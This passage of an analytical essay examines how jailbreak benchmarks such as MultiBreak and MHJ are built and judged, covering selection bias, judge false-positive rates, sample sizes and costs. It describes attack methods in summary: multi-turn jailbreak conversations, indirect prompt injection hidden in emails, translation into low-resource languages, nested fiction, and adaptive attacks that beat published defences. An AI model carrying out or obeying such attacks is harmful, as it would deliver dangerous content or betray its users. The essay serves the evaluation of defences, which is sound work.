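These two judges also chose the conversations. If a judge tends to misclassify a certain kind of harmless response as harmful, conversations that produce that response are more likely to enter the set, and the same judge then counts them as successes again. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer judges that had not been used in the selection. In four of the ten combinations, including both on Llama-3.1-8B, an older set had a higher ASR than MultiBreak. Song and colleagues present this test as evidence that MultiBreak is not biased towards its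 original judges. MultiBreak still leads in the other six combinations, but I would expect an unbiased set to keep more of its lead.

Red Queen's low figures under Llama Guard may also be partly due to the judge. Jiang and colleagues checked an earlier version of Llama Guard against human labels on 100 responses to their own attack, and it missed 75% of the harmful ones.

To test the method on stronger models, Song and colleagues ran a smaller version of the loop with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the only target. One generator, trained for three rounds, produced 880 conversations. With Llama Guard as the judge, these had an ASR of 36.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 32.4% on GPT-5, which had not been used for selection. The best older set, MHJ, had ASRs of 25.2% and 8.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ASR on GPT-5 was 54.9% for the new conversations and 51.9% for CoSafe. This three-point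 gap could easily be chance, even if each conversation was an independent trial.

The generators did much worse on 50 new intents, which Song and colleagues took from a multilingual collection and chose for being unlike each other. Against the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models in the table, 15% to 21% of conversations with two to six turns succeeded, as did 15% to 18% of those with seven to ten turns.

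### What selection does to the ASR

Comparing those results with the main table shows why an ASR on MultiBreak should not be read as a risk. The 50-intent test appears to have used whatever the generators wrote, without discarding failures. On the finished set, the same three models have ASRs of 27% to 83%, depending on the judge. The gap may be partly because the new intents were harder. But most of a trained attack generator's attempts on those intents failed, and the finished benchmark leaves out the attempts that failed during its construction.

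Keeping only the conversations that succeed also makes them look more reliable than they are. A conversation that works half the time may pass the filter on a lucky run and then do worse when an evaluator repeats it. This may explain why the 880 conversations succeeded only 36.5% or 53.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, the model they were selected against. If the usual threshold of 0.75 applied, they had succeeded far more often during selection.

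Selection can also favour some systems over others, which matters more when comparing defences. Suppose that two models are equally safe, each failing on 30% of all the conversations a generator might write, and that their failures are unrelated. If a benchmark keeps only the conversations that model A fails on, its ASR will be 100% on model A and 30% on model B. Using several selection models reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the benchmark keeps only conversations that at least three of four such models fail on, each of the four will have an ASR of 77%, while a fifth such model will still have 30%. Real models tend to fail on the same conversations, so the true bias should be smaller.

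In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets of ordinary language tasks, using each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions. How the models ranked on the remaining questions depended on which model had done the filtering, and a model did especially badly when the filtering model was built from the same pretrained model. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. The models were small classifiers that predate current chatbots, but the statistical argument also applies to chatbots.

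MultiBreak's results give mixed evidence on whether using a model to build a dataset raises the ASRs of related models. One of the selection models, the rewriter and the DeepSeek model in the table are all built on Qwen models. With Llama Guard as the judge, the two Qwen-based models in the table have the highest ASRs on MultiBreak and the largest increases over MHJ, of 54 and 37 points. But Llama-3.1-8B has the smallest increase, 19 points, although the selection also used a Llama model. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also have the highest ASRs on CoSafe and Red Queen, whose conversations were not selected by testing on Qwen models.

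Song and colleagues can also point to the closed models GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not take part in the loop but, with Llama Guard, fail about as often as Llama-3.1-8B. The conversations clearly exploit weaknesses that many models share. The closed models are a weaker test than they look, though, because Song and colleagues had used older models from the same two companies to filter the starting conversations. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b also come from one developer, so when conversations selected using one succeed against the other, that is little evidence that they would succeed against other developers' models.

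The selection is less of a problem when an evaluator compares two defences on the same base model, because it treats that base model the same way in both cases. Evaluators should avoid comparing a defended Llama model with a defended model from a family that took no part in the selection. A benchmark could make this comparison fairer by publishing each model's selection verdicts. Evaluators could then drop the verdicts of any model related to the one they are testing and apply the 0.75 threshold to the rest.

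### When almost every attack succeeds

An evaluator choosing a defence needs a benchmark with high *separability*, which is how well it tells systems apart. Song and colleagues treat a high ASR as a merit of their benchmark, but a high ASR shows that the attacks are strong, not that they separate systems. A conversation that succeeds against every system, or against none, adds nothing to separability. It takes about 385 independent conversations per defence to tell an ASR of 50% from one of 40%. If selection made the conversations so strong that the same two defences failed 95% and 94% of the time, it would take about 8,150.

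Some of MultiBreak may be close to this point for undefended models. The 2,201 starting conversations succeeded 10.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard as the judge. If they are all still in the set, the 8,188 added later must succeed about 84% of the time for the overall attack success rate (ASR) to be 68.2%. After ten tries, the range across the five models narrows from 16 points to 8, and every model's ASR is between 88% and 97%.

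MultiBreak's attacks succeed far less often against defended models, so it can still tell current defences apart. X-Boundary and NBF-LLM both kept the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B below 25%, and NBF-LLM lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 71.0% to 19.4%. A team that regenerates the set should aim for conversations on which the defences being compared differ. A rule that keeps only attacks that are nearly certain to succeed would tend to exclude those conversations.

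### Drift in subject and meaning

The loop changes the mix of subjects because conversations on easy subjects pass the filter more often. That is how high-risk advice came to have three times as large a share of the conversations as of the original intents. It has roughly ten conversations per intent, compared with about 1.5 for fraud. (These ratios are approximate, since some conversations come from the earlier multi-turn sets.)

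The larger category may therefore contain less information than the smaller one. High-risk advice has about 2,580 conversations on 250 intents. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 670 independent conversations. Fraud has only about 900 conversations, but they cover some 600 intents, so at the same correlation they are equivalent to about 790 independent ones.

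Each round of training may strengthen the drift, because the generators learn from conversations that passed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of loop, called active learning, can introduce selection bias in this way. Advice is easy to attack, and it is also hard to say what counts as harmful advice. For the DeepSeek model's responses, two judges agreed only 22% of the time on legal and governance advice, compared with 91% on financial theft. As in Phang and colleagues' experiments, selection may have increased the share of disputed cases. A quota for each category would prevent the drift, but it would mean more failed attempts on the harder subjects.

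Generated conversations can also drift from the intended attack. Yu and colleagues checked 50 of CoSafe's 1,400 dialogues by hand and found that in three, the final question differed in meaning from the original or had become a weaker attack. That is 6%, but with so few checked, the true number in the full set could be anywhere from about 20 to 230. Drift can distort a comparison because a defence that refuses a question that has become harmless may look better than one that answers it, even though refusing adds no safety.

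MultiBreak's faithfulness threshold guards against this, but not very strictly. It is lower than the 0.7 used to detect duplicate intents, so a conversation can pass while being less similar to its own intent than two supposedly different intents are to each other. The two thresholds are not quite comparable, though, because a long conversation naturally resembles a one-sentence intent less closely. Average similarity on the 50 new intents was well above the faithfulness threshold, at 0.83 for conversations of two to six turns and 0.78 for seven to ten. The rewriting step is a bigger gap, because the rewriter is not given the intent and the published algorithm checks rewritten conversations for success but not again for faithfulness. Checking a few hundred rewritten conversations by hand would show whether this matters.

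Generating more conversations does not add harms that are missing from the starting pool. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than human testers on common benchmarks, faster and at lower cost. It argues that the harms they miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. MultiBreak probably shares this weakness, because the instructions to its GPT judge exclude responses that English speakers could not easily recognise as harmful.

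### How public sets age

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on it, either deliberately or because it ends up in data collected from the web. When Jiang and colleagues trained models on examples of safe responses to their Red Queen attack, the ASR fell below 1% with no loss on general benchmarks. This is a useful defence against that attack, but if two developers both used it, their models would score too similarly on Red Queen to tell apart, and the low ASRs would be little evidence of how well the models resist other attacks.

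A model can be partly exposed to a benchmark without having seen its exact items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items in the training data from paraphrases, exposure to a solution template, descriptions of the benchmark, and repeated public discussion of it. A newly generated conversation avoids exact copies but not necessarily the other forms of exposure. MultiBreak's conversations were new in 2026, but many of its intents come from sets such as AdvBench, which developers have had since 2023. Tests for contamination detect past exposure, but they cannot guarantee that the next model will be free of it.

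The best evidence that safety tests become less reliable after publication comes from guard models, which filter harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared their accuracy on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Sampling error cannot explain drops this large. But the two sets also differ in kind, because the published prompts are openly harmful, while the new ones put the request in a context that the filter has to understand. The study shows that a high score on public prompts can be a poor guide to performance on new ones, but it does not show how much of the drop is due to training on the public ones.

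Rewording the old items would keep the difficulty closer to constant, but a failure on a reworded item isn't enough to show contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of factual questions, found that models often got the original wording right and a paraphrase wrong, as contamination would cause, but that the reverse also happened in many cases. An evaluator who rewords a safety benchmark should therefore count the changes in both directions, as in a paired comparison of two defences. If a defence fails on 40 conversations only in the reworded version and on 38 only in the original, it is sensitive to wording. If the counts are 70 and 8, familiarity with the published text is a plausible explanation.

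When a test set ages, researchers usually generate a new one. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well three leading models could guess missing parts of questions. The models did much worse on newly generated questions about finance and machine learning than on questions from existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had not memorised the new ones. Cao and colleagues plan to expand SafeDialBench every year with new attack methods and to track its versions.

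Regenerating the conversations makes results from different editions incomparable. If one defence has an ASR of 20% on last year's edition and another has 15% on this year's, the evaluator has to run both on the same edition to compare them. Regeneration also changes only the wording if the generator keeps producing the attacks it learned from the old set. Chouldechova and colleagues describe manual testing as still critical for finding new kinds of attack, and a generator could then produce more examples of each. Keeping part of each edition private also helps, because nobody can train on those conversations.

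### Do generated and human-written sets rank systems alike?

These problems would matter little for choosing a defence if generated sets ranked defences in the same order as human-written ones. I found no study that tests this directly for adversarial conversations. MultiBreak's main table allows a rough check, using undefended models instead of defences and MHJ as the human-written set. The check uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed.

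| Set compared with MHJ | Llama Guard as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Red Queen | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| SafeDialBench | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MultiBreak | −0.3 | 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, every set gives almost the same order as MHJ. With Llama Guard, agreement is poor, though SafeDialBench, where people wrote the user's turns, agrees best. Some reversals are too large to be sampling error. For example, with Llama Guard, the DeepSeek model fails much less often than Llama-3.1-8B on MHJ (29% vs. 49%) but much more often on MultiBreak (83% vs. 68%).

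The good agreement under GPT-4o-mini may not mean much. Human reviewers disagreed with the GPT judge on most of the responses they checked from the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and a judge that consistently misses harm from those models will rank them at the safe end on any set of conversations. Changing the judge can alter the ranking more than changing the conversations does. On MultiBreak, the two judges' rankings have a correlation of −0.7.

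Five models is also a very small sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures for AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. MHJ is not a neutral standard either, because its attacks were written for particular models and some of its conversations are in MultiBreak.

Research outside safety suggests that how reliably machine-generated tests rank systems depends on what is being compared. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examined systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic and human-written questions produced much the same ranking of retrieval settings, but inconsistent rankings of language models. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, which may have favoured models with a similar style. By analogy, generated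 conversations might be more reliable for comparing versions of one defence on one model than for comparing models from different families. This is consistent with the expected effect of selection bias, but nobody has tested it on attacks.

A generated test's difficulty also affects how well it separates models. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), one generated test was so easy that all the models had similar scores, and the correlation with the human-written ranking was only 0.753. An attack set that beats nearly every model would also give them similar scores.

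A low correlation could have causes other than machine generation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran twelve models on four established benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than random orderings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on one benchmark, with unsafe scores of 0.04 and 0.06, but on another, every attack against them succeeded. The benchmarks covered different risks, so there was little reason to expect the same ranking from each.

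A fair test of whether generated conversations can stand in for human-written ones would give human writers and a generator the same intents, use judges that had no part in selecting the conversations, and run both sets against a dozen or more defences. It would also split the human-written conversations at random into two halves and measure how well their results agree. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.8, a generated set of the same size as one half that also reaches 0.8 against a human-written half ranks the defences about as well as more human-written conversations would.

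## Human-written sets and what each route costs

MHJ, the human-written set in the comparison above, came from an experiment at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced *red-teamers*, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to get past four defences through an ordinary chat window. The vast majority had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six worked on each defence.

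The intents were 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, excluding its copyright questions. A red-teamer had at most 30 minutes for each behaviour, with no limit on the number of turns. If the model answered only part of the request, a second red-teamer started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked each success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried the behaviour and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, GPT-4o judged the attempts the reviewers had approved and rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

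Each defence therefore faced 240 short adaptive campaigns, one per behaviour. All four defences were versions of Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET interfere with the model's internal representations of harmful content, LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal state, and DERTA trains it to refuse partway through an answer. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
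|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline is that people exceeded 70% against defences with single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. That is true of LAT and CYGNET. RR held out about half the time, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. (CYGNET's automated figures come from its developers' own paper and may reflect a different setup.)

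The red-teamers produced 685 successful conversations on HarmBench and another 22 in a separate biosecurity test. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material before publication, including many items on biological, chemical and computer security, which left 537 conversations. MHJ therefore has the least coverage of some of the subjects where a failure would do the most damage. It also contains only successful conversations, so it has the same kind of selection bias as the generated sets. DERTA, the weakest defence, supplied the most conversations before the removals.

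MHJ also has at most 283 distinct intents, fewer than the 406 that Song and colleagues counted, because the experiment used 240 behaviours and 43 biosecurity questions. The higher count probably arose because conversations on one behaviour can have embeddings different enough to be counted as separate intents. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, MHJ's effective size is at most about 420, instead of the 490 implied by 406 intents.

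### What the 2024 comparison mixes together

These results are two years old and concern a small model. They also compare human attackers who had many turns with automated attacks that had one. The people could react to the model's replies and choose between three temperature settings, while some of the automated attacks used access to the model's internals, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a one-to-one comparison. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing one multi-turn attack with another.

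About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but that doesn't show that the extra turns explain the success, because people who are free to use several turns will use them whether or not they need to. When Gibbs and colleagues put the same content into one message and into several, the overall success rates differed by only three percentage points. *M2S* (2025) rewrites human multi-turn conversations as single prompts and reports that these combine the effectiveness of the long form with the efficiency of the short one. I therefore suspect that much of the human advantage came from skill and from reacting to replies, though neither study isolates those.

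The human test distinguished RR from LAT, which the automated test could not do. Under the combined automated attacks, RR failed on 20 of 240 behaviours and LAT on 24, a gap that chance could easily produce. Against human attackers, RR failed on 124 and LAT on 181. If these were the true failure rates, an evaluator who wanted 80% power would need about 4,700 independent trials per defence to detect the automated gap and about 60 to detect the human one, so a stronger attack can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

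The defences also ranked differently against people. CYGNET had the lowest ASR against automated attacks, but people beat it 19 percentage points more often than they beat RR. CYGNET's rank also depended on which successes were counted. Its chat interface ends a conversation when it detects harmful content, but the red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. Including successes that came after the chat interface would have ended the conversation raises CYGNET's ASR from 70.4% to 77.5%, slightly above LAT's, although sampling error could explain the difference between the two under either count.

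### What later tests found

Automated attacks have improved since then. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including the circuit-breaking technique behind RR, and exceeded a 90% ASR on most of them. In their original papers, the majority of the 12 had near-zero ASRs. This suggests that much of the 2024 gap arose because nobody had adapted the automated attacks to the defences.

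The same team ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. It allows a more direct comparison because participants and an automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The attacks used *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
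|---|---|
| Fixed attack template | 0% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The last row is an ASR@N, with N up to several hundred people, while the search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably. The best individual beat the search by about two scenarios, a difference well within chance, and the search beat the other two people who tried all 29 scenarios. A good search and a skilled person look roughly equal here, but the crowd found failures that both missed.

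*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared success rates on each challenge and found that automated approaches succeeded more often than people on most of them. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

Competitions also produce human attacks, and far more of them than MHJ's red-teamers did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. In a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants had 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. Such events had become routine by 2026. The *Beam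 Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week public bounty with large prizes.

In the later competition, 12.8% of submissions succeeded but only 3.2% of chats did, because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. Many attempts also come from beginners or from people resubmitting the same thing, so an average over all attempts is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

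Success rates from a competition are even less reliable for comparing defences. Nasr and colleagues published rates for 30 pairings of a model and a defence, with and without the defence, and in 17 of them the defended system had the higher rate. I doubt the defences made the systems less safe. Participants chose where to spend their effort, and the scoring rewarded shorter attacks, which encouraged people to keep resubmitting variations of attacks that already worked. The 2026 competition reduced one source of bias by giving the models random names for each participant, which made the default choice of model effectively random.

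### What a usable conversation costs

Neither route has a complete published price. Li and colleagues call human testing "orders of magnitude more costly" than automated attacks. They give no wages or total, but their timings allow an estimate.

A successful conversation took about 15 minutes on average, with averages for individual defences ranging from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes. But the red-teamers also failed on 275 of the 960 pairings of a behaviour and a defence. Including that failed work, each success took an average of 27 minutes if every failure used up one person's 30 minutes, or 39 minutes if it used up two people's. At an assumed $50 an hour, with ten minutes added for review, a usable conversation would cost between $31 and $41.

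Specialist subjects cost much more. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, so Li and colleagues dropped the time limit for the 43 biosecurity questions and stopped after 240 hours. That produced 22 successes, or one about every 11 hours, at about $550 each at the same wage. The successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, which adds up to less than eight of the 240 hours.

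In a live comparison, failed attacks also count as trials, since the defence survived them. Including them lowers the time per trial to between 19 and 28 minutes, before review. However, the evaluator has to spend that time again for every defence, whereas a scripted conversation can be run against any number of them.

Competitions look much cheaper if we count only prizes. The 2025 prize pool works out at $2.77 per successful attack, or $37 for each of the 4,700 that Gray Swan kept for a benchmark. These figures exclude staff, the platform, model calls, judging by machines and government experts, and the participants' unpaid time. The 4,700 attacks also cover only 44 target behaviours. If we treat each behaviour as an intent, with a correlation of 0.3 between attacks on the same one, the set is as informative as about 140 independent attacks, and each of those cost $1,200 in prizes. Competitions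 are a poor way to cover many goals, although they work well for collecting many attacks on a few.

The clearest published price for machine-generated conversations is CoSafe's, which works out to about 29 cents per dialogue. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) instead reports machine time against Llama 3.1 70B, with 1.1 minutes per test prompt for its own method and 1.6 for an established one. If the hardware cost $10 an hour, that would be about 18 and 27 cents per prompt.

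Song and colleagues name the graphics cards they used for MultiBreak but not the hours or the cost. But we can estimate the number of model calls. At an average of four turns, each candidate needs 16 replies from the four target models, plus the eight verdicts. If one candidate in six passed the filters, each accepted conversation would require about 100 replies and 50 verdicts. At a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about 15 cents, not counting rewriting or training the generators.

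Human review could easily cost more than all of this. Two minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour is $1.67, so checking every generated conversation would raise the cost of a 20-cent conversation to $1.87. Checking one in 20 would add about 8 cents per conversation on average. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the judge. No published figure exists for the cost of writing and vetting a new intent, since most sets reuse existing ones. The calculations below assume $20 per intent, or 24 minutes of work at the same rate.

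### How many conversations to write for each intent

The relative cost of intents and conversations determines how many conversations each intent should get. Suppose that an intent costs *a*, a conversation costs *b*, and each of *I* intents gets *m* conversations. The total cost is *I*(*a* + *mb*). The variance of the measured rate is proportional to

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*] / *I*

With a fixed budget, more conversations per intent means fewer intents. Substituting the budget for *I* shows that the variance is proportional to (*a* + *mb*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*]. This is smallest when

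*m* = √[(*a*/*b*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If each intent costs $20 and ρ is 0.3, the best *m* is about 15 when a generated conversation costs $0.20 and about 1 when a human-written one costs $40. For generated conversations, the best *m* would rise to 30 if ρ were 0.1 and fall to 10 if ρ were 0.5. For a paired comparison, ρ is again the correlation between the differences in outcome.

An approximate *m* is enough for the evaluator. The same precision would cost only 16% more with five generated conversations per intent than with 15, but two and a half times as much with one. MultiBreak's average of 3.9 conversations per intent would be the best choice if an intent cost about six and a half times as much as a conversation, which is plausible for a team that took its intents from existing sets.

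### One budget spent both ways

Suppose an evaluator has $30,000 to compare two defences whose outcomes differ on 12% of conversations, as in the worked example of NBF-LLM and X-Boundary. The conversations are scripted, so both defences receive the same ones, and the prices include running and judging them.

| | Human-written | Machine-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per intent | 1 | 15 |
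| Intents | 500 | 1,304 |
| Conversations | 500 | 19,560 |
| Effective size at a ρ of 0.3 | 500 | 3,760 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |

For the same money, generated conversations provide about seven and a half times as much information. Matching the human set's precision of 4.3 points with generated conversations would cost only about $4,000. Most of that cost goes to intents, so making the conversations themselves cheaper would save little.

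The table uses the same gap between the defences for both kinds of attack, but the real gap may differ. RR and LAT were almost 24 points apart against people and less than two points apart against automated attacks. In a case like that, the human set would show the gap and the generated set might not. The reverse could happen if the human conversations were so strong that they defeated both defences.

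### Using a small human set alongside a large generated one

An evaluator can use the generated set to measure the difference between safety methods precisely, and a smaller human-written set to look for what the generated set missed. If $21,000 of the budget goes on generated conversations, it pays for 913 intents with 15 conversations each, and the minimum detectable difference rises only from 1.6 points to 1.9. The human writers can take their intents from the generated set, so the remaining $9,000 can all go on conversations, which at $40 each comes to 225.

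The human set is first used to find missed failures. With 225 independent conversations, any kind of failure that occurs in at least 1.3% of human attacks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. It will appear too rarely to measure, but once the evaluator has seen it, a generator can produce more examples.

The number of writers affects how much information a set of conversations provides. In Li and colleagues' survey, red-teamers described reusing favourite tricks, and one tactic accounted for 111 of the 211 successes against DERTA. If conversations by the same writer have a correlation of just 0.05, then 225 conversations from six writers provide as much information as about 80 independent ones, while 225 from 30 writers provide as much as about 170.

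The second use of the human set is to check the ranking. If X-Boundary's true lead over NBF-LLM is 5.9 points on human conversations too, and we ignore the effect of shared writers, X-Boundary will come out ahead on the small set more than 99% of the time, and its lead will be statistically significant about 72% of the time. If the generated set shows a lead of 5.9 points, the evaluator can be confident that the two sets disagree only if the lead on the human set is below about 1.5 points. With a human set of this size, the evaluator can detect a reversal but would often miss a lead that had shrunk by half. When there are many defences to compare, it makes sense to run the human set only on the two or three that did best on the generated one.

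### Correcting the generated result with the human one

The evaluator can also combine the two sets into one estimate of how the defences differ under human attack. Survey statisticians call this a regression estimator:

corrected gap = *H* + λ(*G* − *g*)

*H* is the gap between the defences on the human conversations, *g* is the gap on the generated conversations for the same intents, and *G* is the gap on the whole generated set. If *g* is smaller than *G*, the defences happen to differ less than usual on the intents in the human set, so the formula raises *H* to compensate. The weight λ reflects how well the generated results predict the human ones, intent by intent. If *H* is 2 points, *g* is 5, *G* is 6 and λ is 0.87, the corrected gap is 2.9 points.

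The correction adds modest precision, because the generated results can only show which intents separate the defences, and most of the variation is between conversations on the same intent. If human and generated conversations on the same intent resemble each other as closely as two generated ones do (ρ = 0.3), the best weight is 0.87. The 225 human conversations then give as much precision as about 280 would without the correction, and the minimum detectable difference falls from 6.5 points to 5.8. Spending the whole $30,000 on human conversations would have lowered it to 4.3.

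The weight λ also has to be chosen from the data. If the correlation between human and generated outcomes were only 0.1, setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the 225 human conversations alone. It would be about as precise as an estimate from 200 human conversations.

For the correction to be valid, the intents for the human set must be a random sample of those in the generated set. If the evaluator picks the ones that look most interesting, their peculiarities will bias the estimated difference between human and generated attacks. The human set must also include every conversation the writers produced, whether or not it succeeded. MHJ contains only successes, so an evaluator cannot use it for this correction.

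The corrected figure describes attacks by people like the writers, who may differ in skill and goals from the attackers a product will face. The same judge should rate both sets. If that judge is harsher on one defence than the other in both sets, the correction will not remove that error.

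## How judge errors change the number needed

The sample sizes so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge's *true-positive rate*, *t*, is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful. Its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. If a defence's true failure rate is *p*, the judge on average reports

reported rate = *t*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

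Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures (*t* = 0.9) and wrongly flags 2% of safe conversations (*f* = 0.02). If a defence fails in 1% of conversations, the judge flags 2.88% of all conversations, 0.9% correctly and 1.98% wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. If a defence fails in 0.5% of conversations, the judge flags 2.44%.

When *t* and *f* are the same for both defences, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*. In this example the gap shrinks slightly, from 0.5 points to 0.44. False alarms have a larger effect because they multiply the variance by about 3.5. Together, the two effects raise the number of conversations needed per defence from 4,670 to about 21,000. If the judge missed failures but never raised a false alarm, the number would be about 5,190.

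The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, keeping *t* at 0.9.

| True failure rates | Perfect judge | *f* = 2% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 490 | 605 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 1,160 | 1,780 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 4,520 | 8,720 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 6,500 | 24,400 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 21,000 | 92,900 |

Judge errors also reduce the benefit of running both defences on the same conversations, because a mistake on one reply can turn a matching pair into a discordant one. In the comparison of NBF-LLM and X-Boundary, a judge with a *t* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.02 raises the unpaired number by 27%, from 746 to about 945. If the judge's errors on the two replies are independent, the paired number rises by 74%, from 270 to about 470.

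### When the judge is harsher on one defence

More conversations can make up for a judge that has the same false-alarm and miss rates on both defences, but not for one whose rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but its labels give ASRs of 60% and 46%. Its mistakes on the first system are mostly false alarms (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3), and its mistakes on the second are mostly missed failures (*t* = 0.76, *f* = 0.16). With 100 conversations per system, this false gap would be statistically significant about half the time. With 1,000, it would be significant almost every time.

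When failures are rare, a much smaller difference in judge errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose the defence with the 0.5% failure rate tends to explain its refusals at length, and the judge mistakes 3% of its harmless replies for harmful ones, compared with 2% for the other defence. The measured failure rates would then be 3.4% for the better defence and 2.9% for the worse one. With 2,000 conversations per defence, the worse defence would appear significantly better in about 17% of tests. With 21,000, it would do so in about 90%.

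The same problem appears in published results. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Beyer and colleagues reanalysed, the gap on harmful prompts was significant with the automated judge (p ≈ 0.004) but not with human labels (p ≈ 0.38). If the human labels were right and the judge missed no failures, its false-positive rate was about 5% on o1's responses and 12% on Claude's.

With the same judge and the same rates, ten times as many prompts would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming the difference between the human-labelled failure rates of 8% and 10% would take about 3,200 prompts per model because the rates are so close.

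### How often real judges err

A judge's accuracy depends on the type of response. Huang and colleagues measured false-positive rates on responses to attacks that had failed in recognisable ways. HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged 13% of the responses that gave only general advice, but 64% of those that only rephrased the request. A judge that looked for refusal words flagged 36% and 88%. Two defences that deflect attacks in different ways could therefore get very different false-positive rates from the same judge. The measured rates are probably higher than on ordinary refusals, because the study chose types of response that might fool a judge. It also used another model to sort the responses, and a few did contain some harmful information.

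Judges can also treat closely related models differently. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses and found model-specific differences of up to 24%. The four models were all derived from Mistral 7B, so this resembles a comparison of defences on one base model. The differences measure disagreement between the judges and don't show which was wrong. However, Beyer and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers, such as RR.

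The largest disagreement between judges comes from the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked for refusal words gave it a mean ASR of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A Qwen3 model following detailed scoring instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help an attacker.

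With a trained classifier, the same attack had an ASR of 62.7%. The classifier was more lenient than the Qwen3 judge on this attack but stricter on one that uses nested fiction, where it found no successes in 150 cases and the Qwen3 judge found 56. Because the direction of the disagreement changes between attacks, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every ASR. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. Some of the disagreement may also come from how each procedure chose among several responses.

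False alarms accumulate when the attacker gets several tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one response for 39.5% of intents after 50 tries, even if the defence never fails. With a 2% error rate, that rises to 64%. Two defences that never fail could therefore appear 24 points apart on ASR@50 if the judge's error rate is 1% on one and 2% on the other. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests 100 times, the classifier flagged at least one success on 80% of them, compared with 50% for the Qwen3 judge and about 42% in an informal manual review.

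### What MultiBreak's human check found

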